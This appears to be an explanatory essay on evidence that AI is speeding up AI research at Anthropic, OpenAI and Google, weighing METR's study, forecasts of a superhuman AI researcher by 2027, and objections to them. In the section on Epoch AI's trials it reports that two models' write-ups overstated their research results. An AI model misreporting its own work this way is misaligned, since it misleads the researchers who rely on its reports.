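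This explanation fits the timing well and is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also explains why each company seems to have sped up only once. But it was written without access to METR's hidden evidence, which may include data on how Anthropic trained its models.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) breaks the calculation into three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

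1. Models improve through more training compute as well as better software. If training compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if software normally provides two-thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2.
2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed has to rise by the square of the desired gain. A gain of 2.5 therefore requires researchers to work 6.25 times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times.
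3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times.

Working ten times as fast means doing everything at that speed, including reading, thinking and talking, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. This would be worth much more than giving each researcher ten assistants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up "serial labor acceleration" and describes even a fourfold one as very unlikely at the time.

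The estimate of ten is sensitive to the assumptions. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress.

Cotra's figure is close to the average that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

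The amount of code written is a poor substitute for such reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that lines of code per engineer per day were eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Writing code is also only one part of research.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the study to forecast superhuman AI. They first separated AI's contribution from the rest of the speed-up. If overall progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to their figure of 1.7. This figure is uncertain because METR's estimate is. With the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would give about 1.2 for AI alone, and one of 3 would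 give about 2.4.

A speed-up of 1.7 is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, even though most other developments had been slower than the scenario predicted. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own forecasting model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The forecast has two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which for Lifland and colleagues means all white-collar work. It would be superhuman AI in the broad sense, but might still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a pipe.

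They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
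| Run the group's own model and keep only simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the contributors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the contributor who most strongly expected fast progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

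The methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If Anthropic's recent gains came from a one-time change, most of the extrapolations would be too early for the same reason. The calculation also uses the polls, although Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overestimate their own speed.

The February date has a further weakness, since it takes the speed-up of 1.7 as given. Suppose the only possibilities were a speed-up of 1.2, to which the model gave 96%, and one of 1.7, to which it gave 4%. If METR's evidence is five times as likely when the true figure is 1.7, the probability of 1.7 rises to

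(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) = 17%.

Someone who trusted the model would therefore still think METR's estimate was probably too high. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model was wrong. They may be right, but they could not identify the error, so the exact month deserves little weight. Their overall forecast is later than February partly because a lower estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 fits slower growth better, and partly because they also considered the simpler methods.

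Whether progress keeps speeding up also depends on bottlenecks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's study. Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people had concluded far too much from the study.

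He thinks a large part of the speed-up probably came from more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but it did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute used to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45.

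If a company has twice as much experimental compute as the usual trend would give it, software improves 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, even without extra help from AI. If software again provides two-thirds of progress, overall progress is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.37 = 1.24 times as fast, the figure Tadepalli reports.

Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its experimental compute. Each additional computer is more useful to faster researchers, so it would be strange to speed them up without giving them more computing. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so it could probably afford more. But chips may have been too scarce for the company to buy as many as it wanted, and Tadepalli has no direct data on how the company used the chips it had.

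Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that this brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. This follows roughly from the exponents. If labour and compute both grow by the same factor above their trends, labour gets 55% of the credit for the extra software progress. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI's help to researchers. An overall doubling would then include an AI speed-up of only about 1.36 (2^0.44), instead of 1.7.

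The distinction between gains from AI and gains from extra compute matters for the forecast, because no company can multiply its spending on compute indefinitely. This is true even if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, in which case the gains from compute are arguably due to AI as well.

He next objects that the reported gains in researchers' speed are too large to believe. He had calculated earlier that researchers would have to work seven times as fast to explain an AI speed-up of about 1.6. In Greenblatt's model, that is equivalent to multiplying experimental compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 10.8. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI. It should also prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to losing that AI, if a team's speed rises only with the square root of its size, because matching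 a sevenfold speed-up would then take 49 times as many people.

OpenAI put a question like this to its own researchers. As Tadepalli reports, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from late 2025. The same formulas turn both answers into nearly the same speed-up:

(1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) = 1.34 and (1/0.6)^0.5 = 1.29.

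If researchers worked about 1.3 times as fast, overall progress would be only 10–12% faster. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger.

The survey is better evidence than the polls because it asked about a trade-off, which makes people consider how much they would sacrifice. The polls asked for a multiple, and someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%. People may also base their answers on their best days. Tadepalli wrote his first review of METR's study in eight hours with AI and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week, but he doesn't claim to be five times as fast at everything.

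However, the survey measures only the advantage of the newest models over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, so it understates the total effect of AI. It also covers only OpenAI, and Anthropic's internal models may have been better. Researchers may also misjudge the value of their own compute or colleagues. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7 or 12.

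Tadepalli's remaining objection to a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 is that METR studied only AI research. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything as another problem that AI research can solve. Many people who expect that step to take longer think it depends on things outside AI labs, such as data on how lawyers, managers or doctors do work that is hard to score. METR's result isn't evidence against this view. Tadepalli finds the view plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

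A superhuman AI researcher might find methods that learn from much less data, which would weaken the bottleneck. But nobody has shown this, and a researcher that arrived in 2027 would have only months to do it before the end of the year. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate in full, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and still consider 35–65% too high a probability for superhuman AI by the end of that year.

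### Google's results

If AI assistance now determines how fast a company progresses, a company with weaker internal models should fall further behind. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind instead narrowed the gap. He had considered it out of the race six months earlier, when Gemini 3.5 Flash was far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but by November its Gemini 4 models were close to the leading models. Tadepalli acknowledges that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models. Google could also have caught up by spending more.

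In October, Google also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

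However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If he is right, Google's return to the front is evidence that AI assistance works, which would reverse Tadepalli's argument.

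The two statements can be partly reconciled. As Cotra points out, improvements get harder to find, so a trend may stay steady only because AI is doing more and more of the work. The interview also came several weeks after the analysis, and newer models may have helped more. But an executive's general remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google has published no figures showing a change since October.

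### AI doing research without people

Company-wide trends reflect the work of both people and AI. To test AI separately, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

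Two newer models did better but did not match the human method. Their results are hard to interpret because the models had already been exposed to the method, and reproducing a known idea is much easier than coming up with it. Each new model's training data is likely to cover more recent discoveries, so this kind of test needs a steady supply of unpublished ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the failures are of the kind one would expect. Agents can already write and run the code for an experiment, but they have more trouble deciding what would count as a worthwhile answer.

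AI systems do much better when success is measured by a number. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

METR's findings inside Anthropic are consistent with these trials. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". A company can therefore get a large speed-up from AI that would fail as an independent researcher, since people choose the questions and AI carries out the work. The trials mainly cast doubt on the forecast's next step, that AI needing no human researchers will arrive within about a year. They are only moderate evidence against it, because companies have stronger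 models than the ones Epoch AI first tested, and AI may be quickly getting better at choosing experiments.

### Measurements that could decide between the views

Anthropic already has the data to test Tadepalli's main objection. It could publish how much compute its researchers used for experiments in each quarter since 2024, separately from the compute used to train released models, along with the number of researchers. If experimental compute stayed on trend, AI or better methods must explain most of the speed-up. If it doubled relative to trend, METR's 80% is probably too high. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving models and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study halfway through.

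A randomised trial would measure AI's contribution more directly. A company could randomly assign some research teams to last year's model and others to the newest one for two months. People who don't know which team produced which results would then rate them. Random assignment would remove the problem that the best researchers may also be the heaviest users of AI. The trial would be expensive, and two months may be too short for important ideas to produce results. It would cost almost nothing to ask Anthropic's staff how much compute they would give up to keep their AI, and their answers would show whether OpenAI's low figures are specific to OpenAI.

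Future scores could distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration caused by AI speeding up its own development. If Anthropic's growth stays at 29 points a year, AECI will rise by 14.5 points in six months and 29 in a year. If the pace doubles every year, it will rise by about 17 and 42 points. The six-month difference of about three points may be too small to detect, given the large uncertainty in each score. A year's scores would be much more informative, as long as the benchmarks still contain questions that the newest models cannot answer.

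These comparisons must also include unreleased models, dated from when staff could first use them. Otherwise a company that delays its releases will appear to slow down. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also need to report scores on the same index, because Google's steady trend and Anthropic's rising one come from different internal measures.

Testing whether progress in AI research carries over to other work would require a separate study. It would score successive models on jobs that their developers had not trained them for and whose results experts would judge months later, such as writing a business plan or teaching a course. If these scores began to rise as fast as those in programming and mathematics, the AI Futures Project's forecast for the end of 2027 would look much more plausible.
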